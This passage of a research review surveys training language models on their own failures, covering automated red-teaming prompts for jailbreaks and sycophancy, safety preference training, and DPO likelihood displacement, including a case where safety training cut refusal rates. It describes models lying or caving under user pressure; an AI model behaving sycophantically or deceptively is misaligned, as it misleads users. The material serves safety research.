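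The model improved less on outside benchmarks. Its sycophancy score fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, where lower is better, and its political neutrality score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, where higher is better. Its general knowledge scores barely changed. Training on A3's prompts therefore improved behaviour beyond A3's own test, but the results on that test made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

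For jailbreaks, Zhang, Sleight and Benton compared A3 with a simpler way of using the model's failures. The simpler method generated ten times as many prompts as needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst replies, rewrote those replies to be safe, and trained the model on them. The trained model still failed on 12.7% of the new types of prompt and on 19% of prompts like those in training. The researchers think A3 did better because it chose new prompts based on earlier results and adjusted how much weight each kind got.

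A3 also had much less success with Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. It devoted 85% of the training data to ordinary examples to keep the model from losing its general abilities, and sycophancy fell by only a little over 2 points. Settings that had worked safely for Qwen, a model of about the same size, cut Llama's score on a knowledge test from 46% to 12%.

### Rebuilding the preference data during training

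*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these recent studies to the original loop. The researchers used a method they call Self-MOA to train four small models, each with 1 to 2 billion weights, on pairs of their own replies, and kept replacing the pairs as the models changed.

In each of 15 passes, the system takes 1,000 harmful prompts, expands them and disguises their purpose. The model being trained writes several replies to each prompt, and two other models score the replies for safety and helpfulness. Once the system has collected about 1,000 suitable pairs of replies, it trains the model on them, discards them and starts collecting again from the updated model. Some models produced suitable pairs faster than others, so the number of training rounds ranged from five for Qwen2.5-1.5B to eight for Gemma-2-2B.

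On prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, the average safety score improved by 41.2% and helpfulness fell by 9.4%. Some loss of helpfulness is expected on these prompts because the scoring model can rate a harmful answer as helpful. On harmless prompts, helpfulness fell by 4.1%.

Saha and colleagues also trained the same models on about 70,000 pairs from an existing dataset with human supervision. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data, and its safety scores on the provoking prompts were 17.1% better. Human raters also found it safer, though by a smaller margin of 7.9%, and slightly more helpful.

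This is encouraging for training on fresh outputs, but two details make it hard to say how much the negative examples contributed. First, the researchers had removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. That left many failures that were easy to correct, which inflated the improvement over the starting point. They warn that results may differ for models that still have their safety training. The comparison with the human-supervised dataset is fairer, because both versions started from the same weakened models.

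Second, the rejected reply in each pair is the less helpful one, which may not be the less safe one. Safety enters the loss separately, through a term based on the two replies' safety scores. The rejected reply could therefore be a refusal and the preferred one a dangerous answer, leaving only the safety term to correct for it. The two datasets differed in their prompts and labels as well as the source of their replies. To measure the value of fresh failures, the researchers would have needed to compare new replies with old ones while keeping the prompts and labels fixed.

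### Contradiction, hallucination and repetition

The deception results are a recent counterpart to the early experiments on contradictory replies, which looked at contradictions between turns of a single conversation. The main deception benchmark compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally in a separate conversation, and counts a contradiction as a lie.

A sycophantic model can contradict itself within a single conversation by taking back a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" One of the agents' proposals addressed this with pairs of replies written entirely by the model. The model answered a question, was given a standard objection, and then replied under two different instructions, which produced one reply that kept the answer and one that gave it up. DPO then trained the model to prefer the reply that kept the answer. This is close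 to the original idea of training on a model's own contradictions, although an instruction produced the bad reply, as in NEAT. But 98% of the proposals for sycophancy used self-distillation instead, and so did the winner.

The automated researchers also produced the best-documented results on hallucination among the recent experiments described here. They worked on cases where the model adds claims that a source document doesn't support. As with contradictions, everything needed to spot the mistake is in the prompt. On one of the benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B initially gave a faithful answer 57.7% of the time. The best method closed 40% of the gap overall, and the same improvement on this benchmark would raise the figure to about 75%. The improvement carried over to a secret benchmark on summaries and to a model with 8 billion weights. But about 88% of the proposals relied mainly on supervised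 fine-tuning, so the result is better evidence for training on faithful answers than for penalising unfaithful ones.

The researchers treated repetition mainly as a possible side effect of the training. A model that produces nonsense can get a good safety rating because it no longer says anything harmful. In the experiments on the two larger models, they checked for replies that had fewer than three words, or in which fewer than 40% of the words were distinct. A conversation failed if every reply in it was like this. Before the training, about 99% or more of conversations passed. The check detects only severe repetition, but by that measure the looping text that made up so much of GPT-2's output was rare in these models, so there were very few failures to train on.

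## Which failures teach the most, and are good examples needed too?

Several studies have varied the bad outputs used in training or removed the good ones, mostly on maths and science questions. They suggest that plausible mistakes teach more than obvious ones, and that failures from another model can work too. Training a model only on its wrong answers can improve its maths for a while, but safety training seems to need good examples as well.

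### Must the failures be the model's own?

Training against a contradiction that a chatbot would almost never produce does little to reduce its actual mistakes. Depending on the loss function, it can also disturb the model.

Unlikelihood training has little effect on words the model would never choose, so such an example does little damage. DPO can change the log-probability of a one-in-a-million reply as much as that of a common one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this change depends on the gap between how often the reply wins its comparisons and the win rate implied by the model. DPO scores replies relative to the reference model, so at the start of training the implied win rate is 50% for every reply. A reply that always loses therefore starts with the same gap whether the model writes it often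 or never.

They also describe a weakness of DPO: its loss depends only on the replies in the data, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss with arbitrary probabilities for all other replies. Suppose the ideal model gives a good reply a probability of 90%, a human-written bad reply 1%, and everything else 9%. A model that gives them 45%, 0.5% and 54.5% has the same loss, because the ratio between the two replies in the data is unchanged. The remaining 54.5% could consist entirely of the model's own habitual mistakes.

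This theory treats each reply separately, but real models share weights across replies. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single preference pair, the probabilities of most other replies barely changed, but a reply similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. Training against failures the model didn't produce itself could similarly affect the model's own failures. If a person writes "jogging has always been my passion" for a character who hates running, training against that line might also make "I love running" less likely.

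Few experiments vary only the source of the negative examples. Lanchantin and colleagues got much better results when they refreshed the samples during training, but this changed both the good and bad replies. Kim and colleagues changed only the good ones. They replaced the preferred replies in an existing dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. Training that model on the new pairs produced one that beat a model trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, and a second round raised this to 58.6%. The new replies were better and also came from the model itself, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

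The closest thing to a direct test favours failures written by another model. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions to maths problems. They then used DPO to train three other models, with each model's own correct solutions as the preferred outputs and the convincing wrong ones as the rejected. For comparison, they ran DPO with ordinary wrong solutions, apparently sampled from the model being trained.

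All three models had already gone through reinforcement learning. This table shows their average scores on seven benchmarks, five of them in maths:

| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

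These are plain averages of the published scores. The paper's own averages are lower because the sum of the seven scores was divided by eight. The convincing solutions improved on reinforcement learning by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, although the average improvement claimed in the abstract is 2.03%.

The comparison with ordinary wrong solutions looks stronger, but much of it depends on one benchmark, GPQA, which has hard science questions with four options each. After training on ordinary wrong solutions, the 3B Qwen model and the Llama model both scored 21.2% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing. Without GPQA, Llama scores higher with ordinary wrong solutions than with convincing ones, by 28.5 to 27.8, but both Qwen models still score higher with the convincing ones. A retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the convincing solutions, so for Llama they came from a different model family.

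These results show that a model's own failures aren't always the best ones to use, since using them made all three models slightly or considerably worse. They don't show that failures from other sources are better in general, because the two sets also differed in how convincing the mistakes were. Meta's experience with BlenderBot 3 suggests otherwise, since unsafe replies from the large deployed chatbot did little to make a smaller one safer.

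### How bad should a failure be?

Di and colleagues reasoned that a model quickly learns to avoid obvious errors, after which it can learn only from subtle ones. To get subtle errors, they reversed the usual reward. The writing model earned the most for a wrong final answer, plus a bonus if the reasoning looked sound to a reward model and a second language model. A correct answer earned at most a small bonus. They also penalised answers in the wrong format, so that the model couldn't fail by leaving the answer out.

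In one published example, the reward model gave a convincing wrong solution a score of 3.34, slightly above the correct solution's 3.21. An ordinary wrong solution got −3.13. In an automatic analysis, most ordinary failures were errors of logic, such as a false premise or an invalid step. Convincing failures more often involved a wrong theorem, fact or definition within otherwise coherent reasoning.

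The researchers also removed parts of the reward and retrained the 7B Qwen model, this time without reinforcement learning first. Its average on the five maths benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 34.5 after training on convincing solutions made with the full reward. When they removed the reward model's bonus for sound-looking reasoning, the average after training was 32.3, lower than before training. This is better evidence that plausibility matters than the main comparison, because the same kind of writing model produced both sets of solutions.

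Removing the requirement that rejected answers be wrong lowered the average the most, to 27.0. Some of the rejected solutions could then be correct, so training could penalise good work. The same risk applies to any training loop without an answer key, because the most useful failures are the ones that look most like good outputs, and a labeller is more likely to get those wrong. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem however persuasive the reasoning is, but there is no such check on a safety classifier's labels.

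Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. One of theirs asks which substance is a compound, with table salt as the right answer. They trained with three kinds of wrong answer:

- another option from the same question, such as "salt water";
- a wrong option from a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements";
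- text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano".

The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more the model improved. Before training, Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 60% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Training on correct answers alone raised its accuracy to 66%, and adding wrong options from the same questions raised it to 81%. Using unrelated text as the wrong answers still raised it to about 70%.

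The improvement also came quickly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight extra updates and added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so it must already have had the knowledge.

However, their method doesn't make wrong answers less likely in the model's own output. It trains one copy of the model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, both with the ordinary loss, so the second copy becomes more likely to give wrong answers. To answer a question, the system scores each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus that under the second, then picks the option with the highest score. This separates the effects of the two kinds of example, but the combined system can't easily generate text, so the researchers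 tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

The second copy may also have learned to recognise the kind of wrong option that test writers invent, since the training and test questions came from the same source. This would help with the test but not with a chatbot's spontaneous mistakes. The gain from unrelated text suggests that near-misses don't explain all of the improvement. The subtraction may also correct for how common each option's wording is, so that an option no longer scores well just because it contains familiar phrases.

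For contradictions, a near-miss might be a reply that fits the conversation in tone and subject but changes one fact. For safety, it might be a mostly sensible answer with one dangerous instruction. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues instead chose the most harmful of 50 replies as the rejected example, which gives a clear contrast but may concentrate training on faults that are already easy to recognise. The two replies probably shouldn't be too similar, since training on nearly identical pairs can make the preferred reply less likely along with the rejected one.

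### When most of a failure is right

A near-miss also contains a lot of good text. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, measured how much by training a model to imitate failures. They collected two sets of 19,000 long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to the same problems, one with correct final answers and one with incorrect ones. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on each set, using the ordinary loss.

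On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, the model trained on correct solutions scored 52.8% and the one trained on incorrect solutions scored 41.7%. The standard instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model scored 10%. The model trained on incorrect solutions learned a great deal about solving problems from them, and many of those solutions contained sound steps, checks and corrections before reaching a wrong answer.

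A loss that penalises every token of a failed solution also penalises the checks and corrections in it. Yang and colleagues therefore split each failed solution into steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller model trained to score reasoning steps then judged each step, which counted as correct only if both judged it correct. After a mistake, later steps counted as wrong until the solution fixed the mistake or tried another approach.

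Training then multiplied the penalty on correct steps by a number between −1 and 1. At 1, a correct step gets the full penalty, at 0 it gets none, and below 0 the model learns to make it more likely. With the same training data, this method did better than DPO and an offline version of GRPO on hard maths problems and on a coding benchmark outside the training data.

Judging a long chatbot reply sentence by sentence would need a similar rule, because a harmless-looking sentence can depend on an unsafe one before it.

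### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model needs good examples. They split reinforcement learning into two halves, one that trains only on the model's correct solutions and one that trains only on its incorrect ones. For each of the 7,500 maths problems in the training set, the model sampled eight solutions and a program checked the final answers. They compared both halves with PPO and GRPO, which use all the solutions.

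They measured success with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. To estimate it, they drew $n$ solutions per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 256 solutions are correct, the problem counts for 0.8% in Pass@1, 75% in Pass@128 and 100% in Pass@256. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable the model is, while Pass@256 also rewards solutions it finds very rarely.

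These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. The last row trains on wrong solutions at full weight and correct ones at a tenth of the weight:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC 2023, Pass@1 | AMC 2023, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
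| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Wrong, plus weak correct | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only on wrong solutions raised Pass@1 almost as much as the full methods did. It also left Pass@256 at least as high as before, whereas training only on correct solutions lowered it on all three tests. The AIME figures are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to only two problems. The results on MATH, a much larger test, are more reliable. Training on wrong solutions preserved the range of MATH problems the model could solve but didn't extend it.

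### Why did variety survive?

Zhu and colleagues explain this with the gradient. In an invented example, a model can add (40%), subtract (20%) or divide (40%), and all but dividing lead to the right answer. Suppose the model samples "add" and gets a reward. A step of size 1 raises "add" to 63% and lowers "divide" to 23%, but it also lowers "subtract" to 14%, even though subtracting also works. If the model instead samples "divide" and gets a penalty, "divide" falls to 21% and both correct methods become more likely, with "add" rising to 56% and "subtract" to 23%.

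This can't be the whole explanation, because the model sometimes samples "subtract" and gets a reward for that too. Averaged over all possible samples, training on correct solutions pushes the logits by +0.16 for "add", +0.08 for "subtract" and −0.24 for "divide". Training on wrong solutions gives the same averages, because the probabilities of correct and wrong solutions always add up to 1, so raising one total lowers the other by the same amount. The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues define therefore differ only by a constant.

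So the difference must come from practical details, such as the limited number of samples and the use of each batch for several updates. A likely source is problems that the model already solves every time. These provide no wrong solutions to train on, but training on their correct solutions keeps making whichever ones the model happened to sample more likely, at the expense of others that are just as good. These changes cancel out on average but not necessarily in a single run, and a method that becomes rare enough may never be sampled again.

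The training records are consistent with this. The model trained on correct solutions soon had the highest share of problems on which all eight samples were right. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell quickly. Entropy stayed close to its original level in the model trained on wrong solutions. PPO and GRPO were in between.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, with up to 64 samples per problem. Training on wrong solutions brought its Pass@64 on MATH to 98.0% and its Pass@1 to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% the original model reached in thinking mode. GRPO did equally well, but training on correct solutions alone did not improve the model and lowered its results on two of the tests. Negative examples seem to have removed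 habits that kept the model from using an ability it already had.

Training only on good examples can fail too. Yang and colleagues took a model already trained extensively on good solutions and trained it further on only its own correct solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 dropped by 7.5%, and every method that also used the failures did better. More good solutions may add little when a model has already imitated many of them.

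But when Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong solutions alone for hundreds of updates, performance declined noticeably. They saw no such decline when they included correct solutions at a tenth of the weight, so a small amount of positive training was apparently enough to prevent it. All their experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at maths, so the probability taken from wrong solutions could shift to good alternatives.

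### Penalties without an answer key

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a model without checking any answers. The model first solves a problem, then writes an instruction designed to make a solver fail, such as one to reason carelessly. Two frozen copies of the model then compute how likely each token of the solution is, one with the bad instruction and one without it. Training lowers the probability of each token that the bad instruction makes more likely.

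The difference between the two probabilities sets the size of the penalty:

$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; p_{\text{bad}}(y_t) - p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \frac{G_t}{2 - p(y_t)} + \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(y_t) \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{p(y_t)}$$

If the bad instruction raises a token's probability from 30% to 50%, then $G_t$ is 0.2. If it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged, there is no penalty. The first part of the loss also has little effect on tokens whose probability is near 100%. With $G_t$ at its maximum of 1, the downward push on the token's logit peaks at 0.125, when the token's probability is two thirds, and drops to about 0.01 at 99%. Plain unlikelihood would push the logit down by 0.99 at that probability.

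The three models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points respectively across seven maths benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024. It also roughly doubled its use, on competition problems, of words such as "Wait", which often introduce a check or a change of direction.

It is less clear that the method finds real flaws in reasoning. When Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the gains were still competitive. They also found that tokens affecting a solution's style got, on average, 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens affecting its content, depending on the version. That was better than the 5.4 times they found for the method they compared it with, but a filter that isolated errors of reasoning would give more weight to content tokens. The training may mostly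 teach the model to be less easily distracted, or to check its work more often.

This method also combines penalties with some positive training. Pei and colleagues include the second part of the loss to keep the model near its starting point. This part only raises the probability of the token the model wrote, so it works like a weak positive example, with $\alpha$ set to 0.01. When they removed it, the model drifted far from its starting point and training collapsed after about 120 steps. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a little positive training made the process much more stable.

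### Why safety may need good examples

Penalties are unusually informative in maths because nonsensical answers fail the check along with mistaken ones. If a model starts writing gibberish, training makes the gibberish less likely. A safety labeller that looks only for harm would pass both gibberish and needless refusals, so penalties alone would not push the model back towards useful answers.

The benefit of variety also differs between maths and chatbot safety. Pass@256 counts a maths problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is correct, but a safe chatbot has to avoid even one bad reply. If a chatbot fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 256 independent replies is about 92%. Training that preserves rare behaviour could also preserve rare failures.

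Another difficulty, which Zhu and colleagues discuss, is that "training only on failures" can lack a fixed meaning when a reward model scores the replies. Developers often subtract a batch's average score from each reply's score, so the same reply can count as bad in a strong batch and good in a weak one. This problem doesn't arise when a program checks maths answers, because it marks each answer right or wrong regardless of the others.

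In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to train models for safety without labelled good examples. They argued that people can recognise a harmful reply more easily than they can define a good one, and that the preferred replies in safety datasets, which DPO would teach a model to imitate, are sometimes harmful themselves. They also warned that simply lowering the probability of bad replies can ruin a model.

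Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), compares each human-labelled bad reply $y_l$ with several replies $y_1, \dots, y_K$ sampled from the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}^-}(y_i \mid x)} \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}^+}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The formula is DPO with an average over the model's own replies in place of the single preferred reply. It can use two reference models: a more harmful one, such as the original model, for the sampled replies, and a more helpful one, such as a recent version, for the bad reply. Training on its own replies keeps the model from forgetting how to answer, and nobody has to label them. Some may be harmful, but if one of ten samples is harmful, it gets only a tenth of the weight in the average. To make harmful samples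 less common, the researchers added moral instructions to some prompts when sampling.

They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and scored its replies with two reward models. Lower is better for harmfulness and higher is better for helpfulness:

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Reversed steps on bad replies only | 1.21 | −12.01 |
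| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| DPO with own samples as preferred replies | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 |

Training on the bad replies alone barely reduced harmfulness. The model's score on a general knowledge test didn't change either, so the training may have been too weak to have much effect. Adding the model's own samples as preferred replies worked far better, and also beat DPO with the dataset's original preferred replies. But that version used about 168,000 replies rather than 28,000, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

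D2O reduced harmfulness the most but also made replies somewhat less helpful, and they scored lower on helpfulness than those of DPO with the model's own samples. The reward models were trained on the same family of safety data as the chatbots, so the scores may overstate how much of the improvement would carry over to other kinds of harm.

Duan and colleagues describe this as alignment using only negative samples. The human labels are all negative, but the training also makes the model's own replies more likely while making the bad ones less likely. Their results therefore support getting good examples with less human work, rather than doing without them. This works only if the model already gives mostly acceptable replies, or does so when instructed to. On a prompt where nearly every sample is harmful, averaging wouldn't help, and someone would have to supply a better reply. Meta's researchers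 did this when they taught the smaller BlenderBot 3 model to suggest another topic.

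## Where does the probability taken from a bad output go?

The probability that training takes from a bad reply must go to other replies. Pairing the bad reply with a good one doesn't guarantee that the good one becomes more likely, because a loss such as DPO's can fall while both become less likely. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this drop in the good reply's probability.

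Suppose a preferred reply starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −11. After some DPO training they are at −12 and −20. With the starting model as the reference, the gap has widened by

$$D = (-12 + 10) - (-20 + 11) = 7$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693 to −log σ(0.7) ≈ 0.403. Yet the preferred reply is now about 7 times less likely than before, and the rejected one about 8,100 times less likely. 90% of their combined probability has moved to replies outside the pair.

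The loss would also be 0.403 if the preferred reply had risen to −3 and the rejected one had stayed at −11. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that training can drive the loss towards its minimum just by pushing the rejected reply's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. They trained a small Qwen model with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, and both replies became less likely. That many passes is extreme, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that preferred replies also became less likely on average in data the model hadn't trained on.

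### Why preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

How much this matters depends on which replies gain probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if those replies are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see where the probability went, they studied a simple case with one prompt and single-token replies. The prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first trained three models on 1,000 such prompts with the ordinary loss, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with different prompts.

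| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | another form of "No"; several forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | other forms of "No"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | other forms of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | other forms of "Yes" |

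The "other forms" differ only in a capital letter or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. The last row is therefore harmless, even though the preferred token lost almost all its probability. In the first three rows, where the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The percentages are averages and show the largest fall between any two points in training, so the fall by the end of a run may be smaller.

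Earlier explanations attributed the effect to long replies, large numbers of training examples or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. None of these is necessary for the effect to occur. The experiments used one example with one-token replies, and the results were similar for models without the initial fine-tuning.

The cause lies in how a model computes its logits. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and it stores another list, the unembedding $W_z$, for every token $z$ in the vocabulary. The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so it changes each token's logit in proportion to

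$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

In an invented example with lists of two numbers, "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1). For each unit that $h$ moves in this direction, the logit of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 4, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. If $h$ starts at (1, −2), the probabilities change like this:

| Units moved | No | Never | Yes |
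|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 48.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% | 0.2% | 87.9% |

At first, training seems to work, and the probability of "No" rises. But "No" and "Never" share many features that distinguish them from "Yes", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it away from "No", though more slowly. Eventually "Yes" becomes the most likely answer.

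DPO also changes the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues prove that in the one-token case, if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, these changes would never lower the preferred token's probability. This is why DPO looked harmless in the earlier four-token example, where each step changed the logits directly.

### A measure of similarity

For longer replies, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues combine them into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

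$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred reply. The score is the inner product of the two replies' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. A higher score predicts more displacement. If the sums are (3, 1) for the preferred reply and (4, 2) for the rejected one, the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If the rejected reply's sum is (1, −3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10.

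The underlying theory gives every combination of positions its own coefficient, whereas the score sets them all to 1. This is a rough simplification, since only about 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models the researchers checked, but the score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the pairs in a dataset by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred replies lost, while in the groups with low scores the preferred replies became more likely.

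The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other didn't predict displacement, although earlier researchers had suggested it would. Two replies that look quite different to a reader can therefore still be risky to train on as a pair.

The score also depends on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive, so a long rejected reply tends to get a high score because it adds more positive terms. The data-filtering experiments therefore used a version of the score corrected for length.

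### Pairs of two refusals

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two replies to every request. A judge model marked each reply as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model chose the better reply when both were refusals or neither was. Each model then trained on its own pairs with DPO.

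The training reduced refusals, although it was meant to increase them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models had already refused most requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses in the pair were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal to raise that of another made refusals less likely in general and harmful answers more likely.

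Choosing at random between two replies of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences probably weren't the cause. The refusal rate fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers.

Pairs that a model writes itself are especially prone to this problem because its two replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. The better the model behaves, the more often both replies are good. If it refuses 80% of the time, independently for each reply, 64% of pairs contain two refusals and 32% contain one of each kind. At a refusal rate of 95%, the shares are about 90% and 10%. A method that always keeps the replies with the highest and lowest reward scores would train on the two-refusal pairs, and training on such pairs made the fault worse in this experiment.

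There is also a mathematical reason for caution. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably makes preferred replies less likely. It rests on the average log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. For replies sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p) \le 0$$

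KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is positive unless they are identical. So if the model changes at all, the log-probability of the replies it used to write must fall on average. This applies to self-generated pairs because both replies are samples from the original model. The preferred replies do not inevitably lose probability, though. They are a selected half of the samples and can gain as long as the rejected ones lose more, as happened in the low-scoring groups.

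### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also happen because the rejected output was already very unlikely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trace this to the reversed step, which raises the logit of the most likely alternative the most. If the penalised token had little probability to lose, that alternative's gain must come mostly from the other alternatives. They call this the squeezing effect.

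The earlier four-token example about running shows the difference. The table compares a reversed step of size 1 against "love", which would begin a contradiction, with the same step against "teaspoon", which is nonsense:

| Token | Before | After penalising "love" | After penalising "teaspoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 56.8% | 38.9% | 63.6% |
| hate | 34.5% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| avoid | 7.7% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
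| teaspoon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Penalising the likely mistake helps every alternative. Penalising the nonsense word makes the contradiction more likely and takes probability from both sensible answers.

Working through the softmax gives a simple rule for small steps. When training penalises token $n$, another token $i$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_n$$

In the example, the sum of squares is about 0.45. If "teaspoon" is penalised, the threshold is 0.44, and only "love" is above it. If "love" is penalised, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The rule also reproduces two trends that Ren and Sutherland describe. Squeezing gets worse as the penalised token becomes less likely, and as the model becomes more confident, which raises the sum of squares.

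Unlikelihood training largely avoids the problem because it multiplies the step against "teaspoon" by about 0.01. DPO lacks this protection because its weight doesn't depend on how likely the rejected reply is. Where the two replies first differ, DPO moves only two logits directly, so squeezing arises at later positions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that handle both images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", for which DPO's weight often doesn't shrink enough to limit the push.

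Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, training them on 5,000 existing preference pairs. They tracked the preferred and rejected replies, rephrasings of both, and various other texts, all of which became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability went, they looked at the token the model ranked first at each position of the preferred reply. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so probability was concentrating on the model's top-ranked tokens, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat themselves after preference training, since a more concentrated distribution makes repetition more likely.

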